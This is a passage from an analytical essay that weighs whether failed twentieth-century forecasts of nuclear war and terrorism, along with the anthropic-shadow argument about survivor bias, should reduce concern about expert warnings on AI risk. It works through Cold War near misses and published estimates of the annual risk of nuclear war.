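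Mueller's own collection points to some accurate warnings that it leaves out. In an entry from July 2007, an official says the latest intelligence reminds him of the warnings the government received in the summer of 2001, shortly before the September 11 attacks. The collection doesn't include those earlier warnings. It includes a 2004 article by the former senators Warren Rudman and Gary Hart and two co-authors, which said there was little doubt that al-Qaeda could detonate a weapon of mass destruction on American soil. But it omits the 1999 warning from a federal commission chaired by the same two men that Americans would probably die on American soil, possibly in large numbers. Someone who knew only the collection would think that Hart and Rudman had given one warning and been wrong.

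The warnings made between the world wars are harder to classify. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor quotes a 1932 parliamentary debate on disarmament. The Labour member Frederick Seymour Cocks said that if disarmament failed, nations would begin an arms race and then fight a war on land, at sea and in the air, until civilisation cracked and revolution followed. Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, thought there was no defence against air attack and that unrestrained air warfare would wipe out civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, spoke of the next war as one in which "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be".

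They were right about the arms race, and a European war began seven years later. They were also right that aircraft would devastate cities, but wrong about the result. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed around 7 per cent of Europe's people, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. He also estimates that tanks, aircraft and other new weapons probably caused less than a tenth of the war's deaths, and says Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations in about ten years.

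Anyone who calls these predictions failures is judging them only by their last clause. A government in 1932 that dismissed Cocks as an alarmist would have been unprepared for a war that killed tens of millions of people. Similarly, a warning that AI will cause extinction could be wrong about extinction but right about a smaller disaster.

Most lists of failed forecasts also leave out mistaken reassurances. Mueller (2005) himself mentions that people underestimated Hitler in the 1930s. He also notes that Wohlstetter's later fear of a Soviet surprise attack assumed that the Soviet Union might prove as clever, lucky and desperate as Japan had been in 1941. If so, the failure to foresee Japan's attack helped produce an exaggerated fear of a Soviet one.

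The nuclear age has its own examples. Realist Revolt's *Wrong Guesses*, a page on an advocacy site, describes an early belief that no state would even contemplate attacking one that had nuclear weapons. But Britain had been a nuclear power for thirty years when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982.

*A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* argues that Pinker describes the mental habits that make people overestimate danger but ignores those that make them underestimate it, such as overconfidence, and that a fair account would include both. A list of failed alarms includes only overestimates, so it can't show which kind of error is more common.

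Experts who gave low or moderate odds are the easiest to overlook, because their forecasts are seldom worth quoting. *Pessimism and Nostalgia in the Second Nuclear Age* (2019) describes Cold War elites as calm about nuclear dangers and more worried about the dangers that came later. In the student survey from the 1980s, 44 per cent thought nuclear war before 2000 was at least as likely as not, while the other 56 per cent either thought it less likely or gave no figure.

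Mueller includes one set of moderate odds in his collection, but as an example of alarm. In a survey of 85 arms experts that Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005, the average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 29.2 per cent. Someone who gives an attack a 29 per cent chance thinks it probably won't happen, and no attack occurred in those ten years.

The next table starts with seventy failed alarms and adds one missing group at a time to show how much these omissions could matter. The numbers are invented, because nobody can recover the true ones from a list of failures.

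| Forecasts counted | Failed alarms as a share of all alarms | Failed alarms as a share of all errors | Failed alarms as a share of all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 failed alarms | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Add 30 alarms that proved right | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Add 40 reassurances that proved wrong | 70% | 64% | 50% |
| Add 60 low or moderate estimates | 70% | 64% | 35% |

People could call any of the three percentages a "false-alarm rate", but they measure different things. Someone who wants to know how often predicted disasters happen, as in the rarity version of the sceptics' argument, needs the share of alarms that failed. Only the correct alarms change that figure, and it depends heavily on how one scores the partly correct ones. If 15 of the 30 were like Baldwin's, and a strict judge counted them as failures, the rate would rise from 70 to 85 per cent.

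Mistaken reassurances matter more to the alarm-bias version because it concerns whether forecasters lean towards fear. The last column shows how common failed alarm was among forecasters as a whole. A newspaper reader in 1960 or 1980 could not have judged this from the headlines, which favoured people who expected the worst.

### Forecasts with a known denominator

To get a fair sample, a researcher would choose the question first and then record everybody's answer. Four of Mueller's entries come close to this standard, and they are better evidence for Pinker's argument than the other 65. Of these four, Lugar's survey supports it the least.

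In 2006 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, asked 116 foreign-policy experts how likely another attack on the scale of 11 September was in the United States by the end of 2011. Five per cent said very unlikely and 16 per cent somewhat unlikely. The remaining 79 per cent said somewhat likely, very likely or certain. No such attack happened. The 9 per cent who had called it certain, about ten people, were wrong, and the rest of the 79 per cent had leaned towards the wrong answer.

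In 2003 David Rothkopf co-chaired a meeting of more than 200 senior business and government executives. He reported that almost three-quarters of them thought a major terrorist strike on the United States was likely before the end of 2004. In 2005 the journalist Steve Coll asked a group of about sixty nuclear scientists and terrorism specialists whether the chance of a nuclear bomb attack on American soil over the next several decades was below 5 per cent. Three or four raised their hands. The period Coll asked about hasn't ended, so his result shows only how common the fear was.

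Schelling, one of the experts in the Harvard and MIT forecast, provides similar evidence from the Cold War. In a 1982 article, he said that a group other than a government might acquire nuclear weapons in the 1980s or, if not then, in the 1990s. Farley's *Nuclear Terrorism* reproduces comments Schelling made 29 years later, when he could not think of any knowledgeable colleague who had found this outlandish. "Something needs to be explained!" he wrote. Mueller's 2012 document omits the 1982 article, so it is incomplete even as a list of failures.

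Forecasters may also have a motive to exaggerate. In his National Interest article, Mueller quotes Michael Sheehan, a former counterterrorism official in New York, who said it was "always safer to predict the worst" because people rarely hold exaggerators to account when nothing happens. An official is more likely to lose his job for missing an attack than for warning of one that never comes.

The surveys and Sheehan's remark make a reasonable case that American security experts overestimated the risk of catastrophic terrorism in the years after 2001. They had just lived through an enormous attack, and several of the surveys asked about similar attacks. That is a much narrower claim than saying that people who predict disasters are generally biased. Nobody quoted so far has produced a comparable survey of experts on nuclear war from the 1950s or 1960s, so we can't say whether Snow and Kahn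 were typical of their colleagues or just more quotable.

### Whether survivors see a misleading record

In *Or: how I learned to stop worrying*, a review of *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist Robert Jervis writes that the most startling characteristic of our era is that "we are still here". Some philosophers reply that people can only observe histories in which somebody survived, which could make the past look safer than it was. This effect is called survivor selection, or the anthropic shadow.

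The second name comes from a 2010 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis* by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* lists the paper along with several later criticisms. In the argument, *P* is the probability that a catastrophe happens, and *Q* is the probability that observers still exist after one.

Imagine 1,000 possible histories of a planet, with a *P* of 50 per cent and a *Q* of 10 per cent. In 500 of them the catastrophe never happens. It happens in the other 500, and only 50 of those still have anyone to write about it. That leaves 550 histories with historians, of which 50, or about 9 per cent, have a catastrophe in their records. A historian who could see all the surviving records, and who took the frequency in them as the probability, would say 9 per cent when the right answer is 50. In general, the share of surviving records that contain a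 catastrophe is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If everyone's descendants are around to keep records (*Q* = 1), the share equals *P* and there is no distortion. If nobody's are (*Q* = 0), the share is zero however large *P* was.

*A Detailed Critique* uses this idea against Pinker, quoting Ćirković's complaint that people "often erroneously claim" we needn't worry much about existential disasters because none has happened in the last thousand or even million years.

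The effect of survivor selection on the nuclear record depends on how many wars would have left nobody to record them. As the last section showed, forty years of peace are about 45 times as probable at an annual hazard of 1 per cent as at 10 per cent. Someone who applies survivor selection at full strength would compare only the histories in which people survive to read the record.

Suppose a nuclear war has a 50 per cent chance of leaving readers alive. At an annual hazard of 1 per cent, about 67 histories in 100 stay peaceful for forty years, and about 16 or 17 of the other 33 still have readers, so 80 per cent of the histories with readers are peaceful. At a hazard of 10 per cent, about 3 per cent are. The likelihood ratio between the two hazards falls from 45 to 28. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, assuming at most one war per history.

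| Chance that a nuclear war leaves anyone to read the record | How many times as probable a peaceful record is at 1% a year as at 10% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 45 |
| 90% | 42 |
| 50% | 28 |
| 10% | 7 |
| 0% | 1 |

Only the bottom row removes the evidence completely. If every nuclear war killed everyone, all readers would find a peaceful record and could learn nothing from it about the hazard. But most of the wars that Cold War forecasters feared belong near the top of the table. The world had about four billion people in the mid-1970s, so most would have survived a war with the hundreds of millions of deaths that Lewis estimated. Even if a full exchange had led to famine on the scale that believers in nuclear winter expect, some people would probably have survived to write about it. The "nuclear wars" in the Harvard and MIT forecast might have been regional, and the accidental explosion that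 Snow would have accepted as fulfilling his forecast belongs in the top row.

Smaller events provide evidence about the risk even of wars that nobody would have survived. If the world had been close to a war of extinction for decades, we would expect survivors' history to include some smaller nuclear attacks, such as a single bomb used against an army or a port. There have been none since 1945, and survivor selection can't explain their absence.

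### The case against survivor selection

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) goes further and argues that there is no such bias, even for events that would kill everyone. In a forum post of the same name, Rose (2024) thought it more than 80 per cent likely that he would come to agree with Thomas entirely. In the discussion that followed, the economist Philip Trammell explained the point with an example.

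In the simplest case, a world lasts at most two years, and a volcano may kill everybody at the end of the first. Beforehand, a person thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in two or one in ten. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have the high risk, of which 250 survive, and 500 have the low risk, of which 450 survive. A person who wakes up in the second year is in one of the 700 surviving worlds. Since 250 of those are high-risk, the probability they give to the high risk should fall from 50 per cent to about 36 per cent.

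Someone who thinks the daily chance of rain is equally likely to be one in two or one in ten should change their estimate after a dry day exactly as they would in the volcano example. Nobody dies in the rain, so the calculation can't depend on whether there are survivors. The volcano eliminates half of the high-risk worlds but only a tenth of the low-risk ones, so being alive in the second year is evidence of low risk.

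The 2010 paper was right that frequencies in surviving records can be too low. Trammell answers that this is true of any event that hasn't happened yet. In a place where it has never rained, the past frequency of rain is zero, which is too low an estimate of the chance of rain. The remedy in both cases is to start with some credence that the event will happen and lower it gradually as years pass without it. Ćirković is right to object when people conclude that there is no danger because there has been no disaster so far, but the years without a disaster are still some evidence about the risk.

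Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. One rule says that people should think of themselves as randomly chosen from all the observers in whichever world is real. Another adds that they should give more credence to worlds with more observers. Trammell showed that both rules give a credence of 36 per cent in the two-year example. To keep it at 50 per cent, a person would have to pick a year first and then choose among the worlds still inhabited in that year, ignoring how many worlds of each kind were no longer inhabited. Trammell didn't know of anyone who defended that rule.

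Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, found a small gap in the argument. If there are two inhabited planets instead of one, the first rule gives about 38.5 per cent and the second still gives about 36. Trammell replied that the difference comes from a separate feature of the first rule, which favours worlds with fewer people even before any disaster could happen. Finnveden found this persuasive. He thought a real anthropic shadow might still appear if people compared themselves only with observers at the same stage of their civilisation's history, but he called that a rather wild assumption. Scott Alexander, another participant, also concluded that the effect could still exist if there are many planets and one accepts "weird things" about which observers to count.

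Thomas's conclusion seems right for the nuclear record, and it would make little difference if it were wrong. The likelihood ratio is 45 in every row of the last table if he is right, and still at least 28 if he is wrong, unless a typical nuclear war had a better than even chance of leaving no readers. Sceptics can therefore treat the long peace as real evidence about nuclear weapons. But a limit Trammell noted applies to sceptics too. Earth's long survival suggests that Earth is hospitable, but it isn't evidence about whether other planets are.

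### Russell's three outcomes

In an online discussion, someone worried about AI asked for past arguments that most people had thought ridiculous despite solid reasoning and weak replies, and asked whether each had turned out true or false. Another participant suggested Russell's prediction of extinction, barbarism or world government, as one that had turned out more or less false. The questioner liked the example but thought survivor selection weakened it. If persuasive arguments for doom were always right, nobody would be left to read them, so the ones people can still read would be a biased sample. Russell's prediction is still a useful test, because world government would have left plenty of witnesses.

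The other participant answered that Russell had allowed for survival. His three outcomes were extinction, barbarism and world government. Extinction would leave no readers, and we can assume that his book would not survive barbarism. If those were the only possible outcomes, anyone still reading Russell would be living under a world government. We are reading him and there is no world government, so his list was incomplete. The questioner conceded the point but still thought there might be some bias.

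Survivorship could make the sample unfair if Russell's claim is made less absolute. Suppose that out of 100 possible histories, 40 end in extinction, 20 in barbarism, 20 in world government and 20 with rival states muddling through. Russell's list covers the first 80. But only the last 40 have readers to judge his forecast, and it would look wrong in half of those. He would therefore appear right only 50 per cent of the time, although his list held in 80 per cent of histories.

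Survivor selection could make Russell look like a worse forecaster than he was, but it can't make his claim correct. He said there was no fourth possibility unless something unforeseeable happened, and readers today are living in one.

The questioner also wanted an example in which people would have survived even if the prediction had come true. Snow's forecast is one, because if a bomb had gone off by accident in the 1960s, nearly everyone would have survived and could have learned that he was right.

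## Why did the predicted nuclear war not happen?

How we should judge the forecasters depends on why the war didn't happen. Historians and political scientists have offered four main explanations: the leaders of the great powers did not want another major war, nuclear deterrence restrained them, warnings of disaster led governments to adopt safer practices, or the world was lucky. Each explanation is consistent with eighty years without a nuclear attack, so we can't choose between them based on the length of the peace. Better evidence comes from what leaders intended, how they behaved in crises, and what crews and warning systems did when something went wrong.

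### A war that nobody wanted

*Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Mueller 2018) argues that the danger was always small. Mueller thinks the statesmen of 1945 did not need the bomb to make them avoid another world war, because they had just come through a catastrophic one that they had tried to prevent. Soviet leaders hoped for revolutions inside other countries and did not plan a war of conquest. Mueller cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who studied the documents at length and concluded that the Soviet side never wished to launch the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. George Kennan, the American diplomat who designed the policy of containing the Soviet Union, wrote in 1987 that he had never believed Soviet leaders wanted to overrun Western Europe, with or without a nuclear threat against them. A Soviet officer who commanded nuclear forces in Cuba in 1962 warned in recollections quoted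 in the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* that "only madmen could unleash a war" by using those weapons.

If Mueller is right, the forecasters misjudged the danger because they saw that governments could destroy each other and assumed that one would eventually try. He describes this mistake as inferring "desperate intent from apparent capacity".

This evidence about intentions is good, and it is the main reason to doubt forecasts of a deliberate superpower war, but it has much less bearing on war by mistake. Mastny also found that every Warsaw Pact scenario began with an attack by NATO, the Western alliance. A government that expects an attack may fire if it believes missiles are on their way, even if it does not want war. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a Chatham House study of near misses, reports that Harold Macmillan, Britain's prime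 minister during the Cuban crisis, had observed that "mobilisation had sometimes caused war" and decided against sending his nuclear bombers to their dispersal bases in case this alarmed the Soviet Union.

### Deterrence

In 1955 Winston Churchill made one of the few famous Cold War predictions that fit the outcome, saying that safety might prove "the sturdy child of terror". Theorists of the "nuclear revolution" later developed the idea. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), they argue that nuclear weapons are so destructive that they limit what states can reasonably do in any crisis and so weaken the temptation to escalate. If these theorists are right, the weapons were keeping the peace and the forecasters misjudged the remedy. Schell wanted to abolish the weapons, and the Harvard and MIT experts wanted the superpowers to abandon the arms race.

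Measuring the effect of nuclear deterrence requires an estimate of how often the great powers would have fought without the bomb. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013) uses a count of nine general wars between 1495 and 1945, each involving two-thirds of the great powers. A new one broke out in about 2.6 per cent of the years that began with no general war under way, and Lundgren assumes a rate of 2.5 per cent a year for a world without nuclear weapons. At that rate, the chance of going 66 years without a general war, as the world had when he wrote, is about 19 per cent. If nuclear weapons prevented every such war, the chance would be 100 per cent. The peace is therefore about five times as probable under perfect deterrence as under none, which is modest evidence that deterrence worked.

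Lundgren's best estimate is that nuclear weapons prevented about 65 per cent of the general wars that would otherwise have happened. If his assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.5 and 99.94 per cent (his 95 per cent credible interval), so the weapons may have prevented almost none of these wars or almost all of them. He also attributes the whole decline in general war to nuclear weapons. If the generation of 1945 no longer wanted war anyway, as Mueller believes, the estimate is too high.

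Mueller adds that nuclear weapons failed to deter the Arab attack on Israel in 1973 or Argentina's seizure of the Falklands. Defenders of deterrence can reply that their main claim is about all-out war between nuclear powers, but there are few cases to test that claim on. The debate continues, and *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) takes up new critiques of the nuclear-revolution theory.

### Warnings and restraint

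The explanation most favorable to the forecasters is that governments heeded their warnings. Mueller partly agrees, writing that a healthy appreciation of the dangers eventually led to better practice in strategy and safety, although he thinks prudence sometimes turned into near-hysteria. The forecasters deserve the credit only if their warnings changed what officials did and those changes made war much less likely.

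Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban in 1963, so neither measure can explain why there was no nuclear war in the fourteen years after the first Soviet test. The Cuban missile crisis had just badly frightened both governments, and it may have moved them more than any essay or public forum. Other reforms also followed incidents. In November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack entered an American missile-warning system as if it were real. The next year NORAD, the command that ran the system, changed its rules on the evidence needed for "launch on warning", which means firing before any enemy warhead has landed.

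Lewis and colleagues doubt that the hotline did much. They think its popular image misleads people into believing that leaders can resolve a crisis, when in practice leaders distrust each other and depend on warning systems that can fail.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the most important Soviet safeguard was perhaps the decision not to rely on launch on warning. That decision seems to have owed little to public alarm. In the second half of the 1960s, a high-level commission that the government had set up to settle a quarrel between rival missile designers recommended that the country be ready to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Its reasons were technical. American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy the Soviet force on the ground, and Soviet radars could not detect an attack early enough to leave much time for a decision.

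The forecasters may have had more influence on the taboo against nuclear use, the widely shared belief that it is unthinkable, because they did so much to make people dread nuclear weapons. The best evidence for a taboo would be restraint towards an enemy that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Lewis and colleagues describe such a case from early in the 1973 war, when, according to an Israeli government aide, the defence minister Moshe Dayan asked the prime minister, Golda Meir, to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration, and she refused. Neither Egypt nor Syria had nuclear weapons, although their Soviet patron did. Her refusal is consistent with a taboo, but also with Mueller's view that nuclear weapons have few uses that conventional ones can't serve.

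In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear specialists how much six safety measures would reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The measures included a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis and a review of each country's safeguards against accidental use. The median expert thought the network alone would cut the risk by 25 per cent and all six measures together would halve it.

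Suppose the Cold War reforms halved the risk of nuclear war. If the risk was 5 per cent a year until 1963 and 2.5 per cent afterwards, the chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1949 to 1989 was about 25 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent if the risk had stayed at 5 per cent. That makes forecasts of a moderate risk more plausible. Snow's forecast implied a risk of 37 per cent a year, which is too high for a halving to make much difference. Even if the risk had halved in 1963, the chance of a decade without an explosion would have been only about 6 per cent.

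### The Cuban missile crisis

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in 1962, said that both sides avoided war over Cuba because they "lucked out". Hatfield's *Luck in War* contrasts this with the view of a later defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that resolve and courage won the Cold War, not luck. If McNamara was right, the forecasters were nearly right too, because war had a good chance of happening. Two incidents from the last days of the crisis illustrate what he may have meant, although he could have reached that view without knowing about either.

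The Soviet Union had sent four submarines with nuclear torpedoes towards Cuba. Their captains could use the torpedoes without a further order from Moscow if depth charges broke the hull or if an enemy fired on them at the surface. The United States told Moscow that its navy would drop practice charges to make submarines surface, but nobody passed the message to the crews. When charges hit one of the submarines, B-59, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no contact with his superiors and thought war might already have begun. According to one crew member, Savitsky shouted that they would die but would "sink them all". Three senior officers on B-59 had to agree before a launch. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to wait for instructions, and the submarine surfaced.

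When papers about the incident came out in 2002, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quoted the director of the National Security Archive, an American research institute, as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". Arkhipov told the story differently in a 1997 talk quoted by the History News Network. He described American planes passing 20 or 30 metres above the conning tower and firing more than 300 cannon shells. Their searchlights blinded the men on the bridge, and for a moment the captain, Savitsky, could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov thought the danger was that Savitsky would dive by instinct, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the planes had been shooting at it or around it.

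Arkhipov played down his own role and how close Savitsky came to firing, according to a press report that the National Security Archive reproduces. The Archive still takes his talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used a nuclear torpedo that night. Savitsky clearly had the means to start a nuclear exchange and some reason to think he was under attack, but it is much less clear that Arkhipov's vote alone prevented one.

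The other incident began over the Arctic on 27 October, when an American U-2 spy plane lost its way and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased it for 300 miles. The American air command in Alaska sent two fighters to escort it home. Because of the high alert, their usual air-to-air missiles had been replaced with nuclear ones, and in practice either pilot could have fired without authorisation. The U-2 ran out of fuel and glided out of Soviet airspace. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote to President Kennedy that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

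Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1 per cent. The peaceful outcome only weakly favours Bundy's estimate. Peace had a 99 per cent chance if Bundy was right, and a 58 per cent chance if the true risk of war was about 42 per cent, the middle of Kennedy's range. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.7 in Bundy's favour.

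### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when relations between the superpowers were unusually tense, a computer at the Soviet Union's early-warning satellite control centre reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment. They found no fault, but they could see no missiles in the satellite's pictures. Petrov doubted that a real attack would consist of only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and unreliable. He reported the alarm as false. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

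In the standard account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Lewis and colleagues say protocol required him to pass on the warning at once, and that his superiors would have had eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Podvig thinks that this exaggerates the danger and that a catastrophe would have been "extremely unlikely" even if Petrov had made the wrong call.

Podvig bases this on the Soviet launch procedure. The original alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, which received false alarms fairly regularly. To act on one, the duty officer there would have had to set up a conference call with the country's leaders. If they believed the warning, they could have sent a "preliminary command", which only made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then normally have waited for proof of an attack, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. There were no missiles,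 so no proof would have come. Podvig also finds no evidence that anyone above Petrov was ready to treat the alarm as real.

He relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no documents about such incidents are available. He also accepts that Soviet leaders could technically have launched on a warning alone. Even so, anyone who says Petrov saved the world has to explain why those leaders would have abandoned their own procedure over five missiles.

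### How near were the near misses?

Lewis and colleagues examine thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 and conclude that the world has been lucky. They argue that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions by using their own judgement, often against the rules. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais disagrees. In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), he reviews 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were careful and that none of the incidents came truly close to nuclear use. The historian Francis Gavin takes a middle position in *How Dangerous?* (2020), where he writes that the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

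They largely disagree about what would have happened if one person had acted differently. Petrov's decision was a safeguard working as intended if another officer in his chair would probably have done the same, but luck if most would have reported an attack. Podvig's research gives Tertrais some support. Soviet operators knew that their warning systems often failed, and they tended to doubt them. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order.

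Luck played a larger part in the timing of the false alarms. Operators dismissed them partly because a surprise attack in peacetime seemed implausible. By chance, the worst computer errors did not occur during the worst crisis, in October 1962, when operators might have believed the same alarms.

A long list of near misses can't show how large the risk was unless we also know how likely each one was to lead to war. If each of a hundred false alarms had one chance in 10,000 of leading to war, the total risk was about 1 per cent. If each had one chance in a hundred, it was about 63 per cent. Alan Phillips, a campaigner for nuclear abolition who compiled a well-known list of mishaps, thought there had been about forty across both sides and that each might have carried a 1 per cent or even a 10 per cent chance of war. At 1 per cent each, the world had a 67 per cent chance of surviving all forty.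 At 10 per cent, it had a 1.5 per cent chance, so the fact that no nuclear war happened is strong evidence against his higher figure.

Snow's forecast required only an accident, and many happened. Podvig counts three Soviet submarines that sank with 25 nuclear weapons between them. In 1977 a missile caught fire and exploded while a crew was loading it onto a submarine, and its warhead landed undamaged in the water. Lewis and colleagues cite a case from the early 1960s in which NATO handlers unloading a bomb from a plane pulled out its arming wires and started the arming sequence. None of these weapons produced a nuclear explosion. Snow was right to expect accidents, but he seems to have overestimated how often an accident would set off a bomb.

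Secrecy limits what either side can prove. Lewis and colleagues warn that the known incidents may be a small part of the total, and that outsiders know little about China or North Korea. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet cases have become public. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* counts thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. Scouras, in the same set of studies on nuclear risk, calls such cases a necessary but incomplete and uncertain guide to the future.

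### Estimates of the annual risk

Several researchers have tried to estimate the risk of nuclear war from this history. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, compares each year after 1945 to the toss of a coin whose weighting nobody knows, where one side means no nuclear war. If all 66 tosses immediately land on that side, the coin is probably heavily weighted towards it. If one toss teeters on its edge first, as he thinks happened in 1962, the coin is probably less heavily weighted. Estimates that count only wars therefore leave out useful information from near misses.

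The estimated annual risk of nuclear war depends on how close one thinks the Cuban missile crisis came to causing one. Kennedy's estimate of the odds, spread over 66 years, gives a risk of about 0.6 to 1 per cent a year. Bundy's estimate of 1 per cent gives about 0.015 per cent a year. Both calculations assume that one such crisis in 66 years is typical, and leave out every other route to war.

Lundgren makes the most detailed estimate of how likely nuclear war was. For the Cuban missile crisis, he takes the midpoint between Bundy's and Kennedy's estimates, about 21 per cent, and lowers it because no major attack or invasion followed. He assumes that all the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as Cuba, and puts the chance of war from crises at 14 per cent for the whole period. For mishaps, he takes Phillips's list, gives most weight to false warnings of incoming missiles, judges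 how likely war would have been if leaders had believed each one, and arrives at 35 per cent. Together, crises and mishaps give 44 per cent over the 44 years of the Cold War, or 1.3 per cent a year. When he allows for crises and mishaps that could have happened but didn't, and for a conventional war that turned nuclear, the total rises to 61 per cent, or 2.1 per cent a year.

This estimate depends heavily on Lundgren's decision to count the 1983 alarm as the one case in which a command mistook a mishap for an attack, even though Petrov reported it as false. Without that incident, his figure for mishaps drops from 35 to 15 per cent. Combined with his figure for crises, this gives about 27 per cent for the Cold War, or 0.7 per cent a year. If Podvig is right about Soviet procedure, the lower figure is the better one. When Lundgren halves or doubles all seven of his main assumptions about crises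 and mishaps, the result ranges from 7 to 91 per cent, or 0.2 to 5.4 per cent a year.

In the 1980s Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott used American records of false alarms from 1978 to 1983 to estimate that a thirty-day crisis would have about a 50 per cent chance of causing nuclear war by mistake. Lundgren reports that A. M. Barrett, Seth Baum and K. R. Hostetler later applied other methods to the same alarms and reached similar conclusions. Such estimates require an assumption about how often a false alarm would lead to a launch, because nobody has ever observed that happen.

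Surveys of experts avoid such models but depend on judgements that nobody can check. Williams and colleagues asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among specialists, 1 per cent among 41 superforecasters and 10 per cent among the American public. Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys, including Lugar's, whose median was 20 per cent over ten years. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project from 2022, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35 per cent, which its forecasters thought similar to the annual risk during the Cold War.

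| Estimate | Event | Basis | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's odds, spread over 66 years | War from a Cuban-style crisis | One participant's judgement | 0.6–1% |
| Lundgren, crises and mishaps | Nuclear war during the Cold War | Model of known incidents | 1.3% |
| Same, without the 1983 alarm | Nuclear war during the Cold War | Model of known incidents | 0.7% |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear use in combat by 2047 | Survey | 0.7% |
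| Lugar's experts, 2005 | Any nuclear attack within ten years | Survey | 2.2% |
| *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war in 2022 | Forecasters' judgement | 0.35% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | Survey | about 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | Survey | about 0.05% |

The estimates vary partly because the questions differ. Lugar asked about any nuclear attack, including one by terrorists, which is bound to be more likely than a war that kills 10 million people. But forecasters can also disagree enormously about the same question. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes how, in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers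 ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion.

Most of the estimates in the table lie between 0.05 and 2 per cent a year. Forty years without nuclear war would be expected at the lowest rate and slightly less likely than not at the highest. None of the estimates is close to the annual risk of 20 per cent or more implied by Snow and by McPhee's informant, although those two forecasts also covered accidental explosions.

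### What each explanation implies about the forecasters

The evidence favours a mixture of the four explanations. Neither superpower wanted a major war, the bomb probably made both more careful, and there remained a modest risk of war by mistake, much of it in a few weeks of 1962. The weakest explanation is that public warnings lowered that risk, because officials had other reasons for most of the reforms. What we conclude the forecasters got wrong depends on which explanation we give the most weight.

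| Explanation | Verdict on the forecasters | Whom it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders did not want a major war | Poor judges of the danger | Morgenthau and the CIA director | Leaves out war by mistake |
| Deterrence worked | Poor judges of the remedy | Schell and others who wanted to abolish the weapons | Peace was also likely if leaders never wanted war |
| Warnings led to restraint | Makers of the remedy | Kahn and the Harvard and MIT experts, who said "unless"; not Morgenthau, who thought prevention impossible | Frightening incidents and technical limits explain many of the reforms |
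| Luck | Nearly right | The Harvard and MIT experts and perhaps Kahn; not Snow, whose implied risk was far too high | Nobody can show how near the near misses came |

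## Is expert alarm about AI the same kind of evidence as expert alarm about the bomb?

The scientists who feared nuclear war knew how a bomb worked, so they could say what it would do to a city and how soon another country might build one. They knew much less about whether a government would order an attack. Comparing their alarm with that of AI researchers requires separating knowledge of a technology from knowledge of how people and governments will use it.

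### Knowing the weapon and knowing the governments

The scientists' record supports this distinction. The Franck Report was almost exactly right about how soon a rival could build a bomb, which was a question of science and industry. Snow went wrong when he inferred that a dozen states would choose to build the bomb because they could. Physicists had no more training in predicting such choices than other educated people.

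The Harvard and MIT experts can't be dismissed in this way. Schelling had spent his career studying how governments threaten and bargain with each other, and several of his colleagues had advised American governments on weapons. They too thought nuclear war likely by 1999. The absence of war doesn't prove them wrong, because they said it was likely, not certain, but it gives no reason to think specialists in strategy foresaw more than physicists did.

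The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on more than 82,000 probability estimates made over about twenty years by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. The average expert was roughly as accurate as random guessing, and specialists did no better in their own subject than well-informed outsiders. Events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen.

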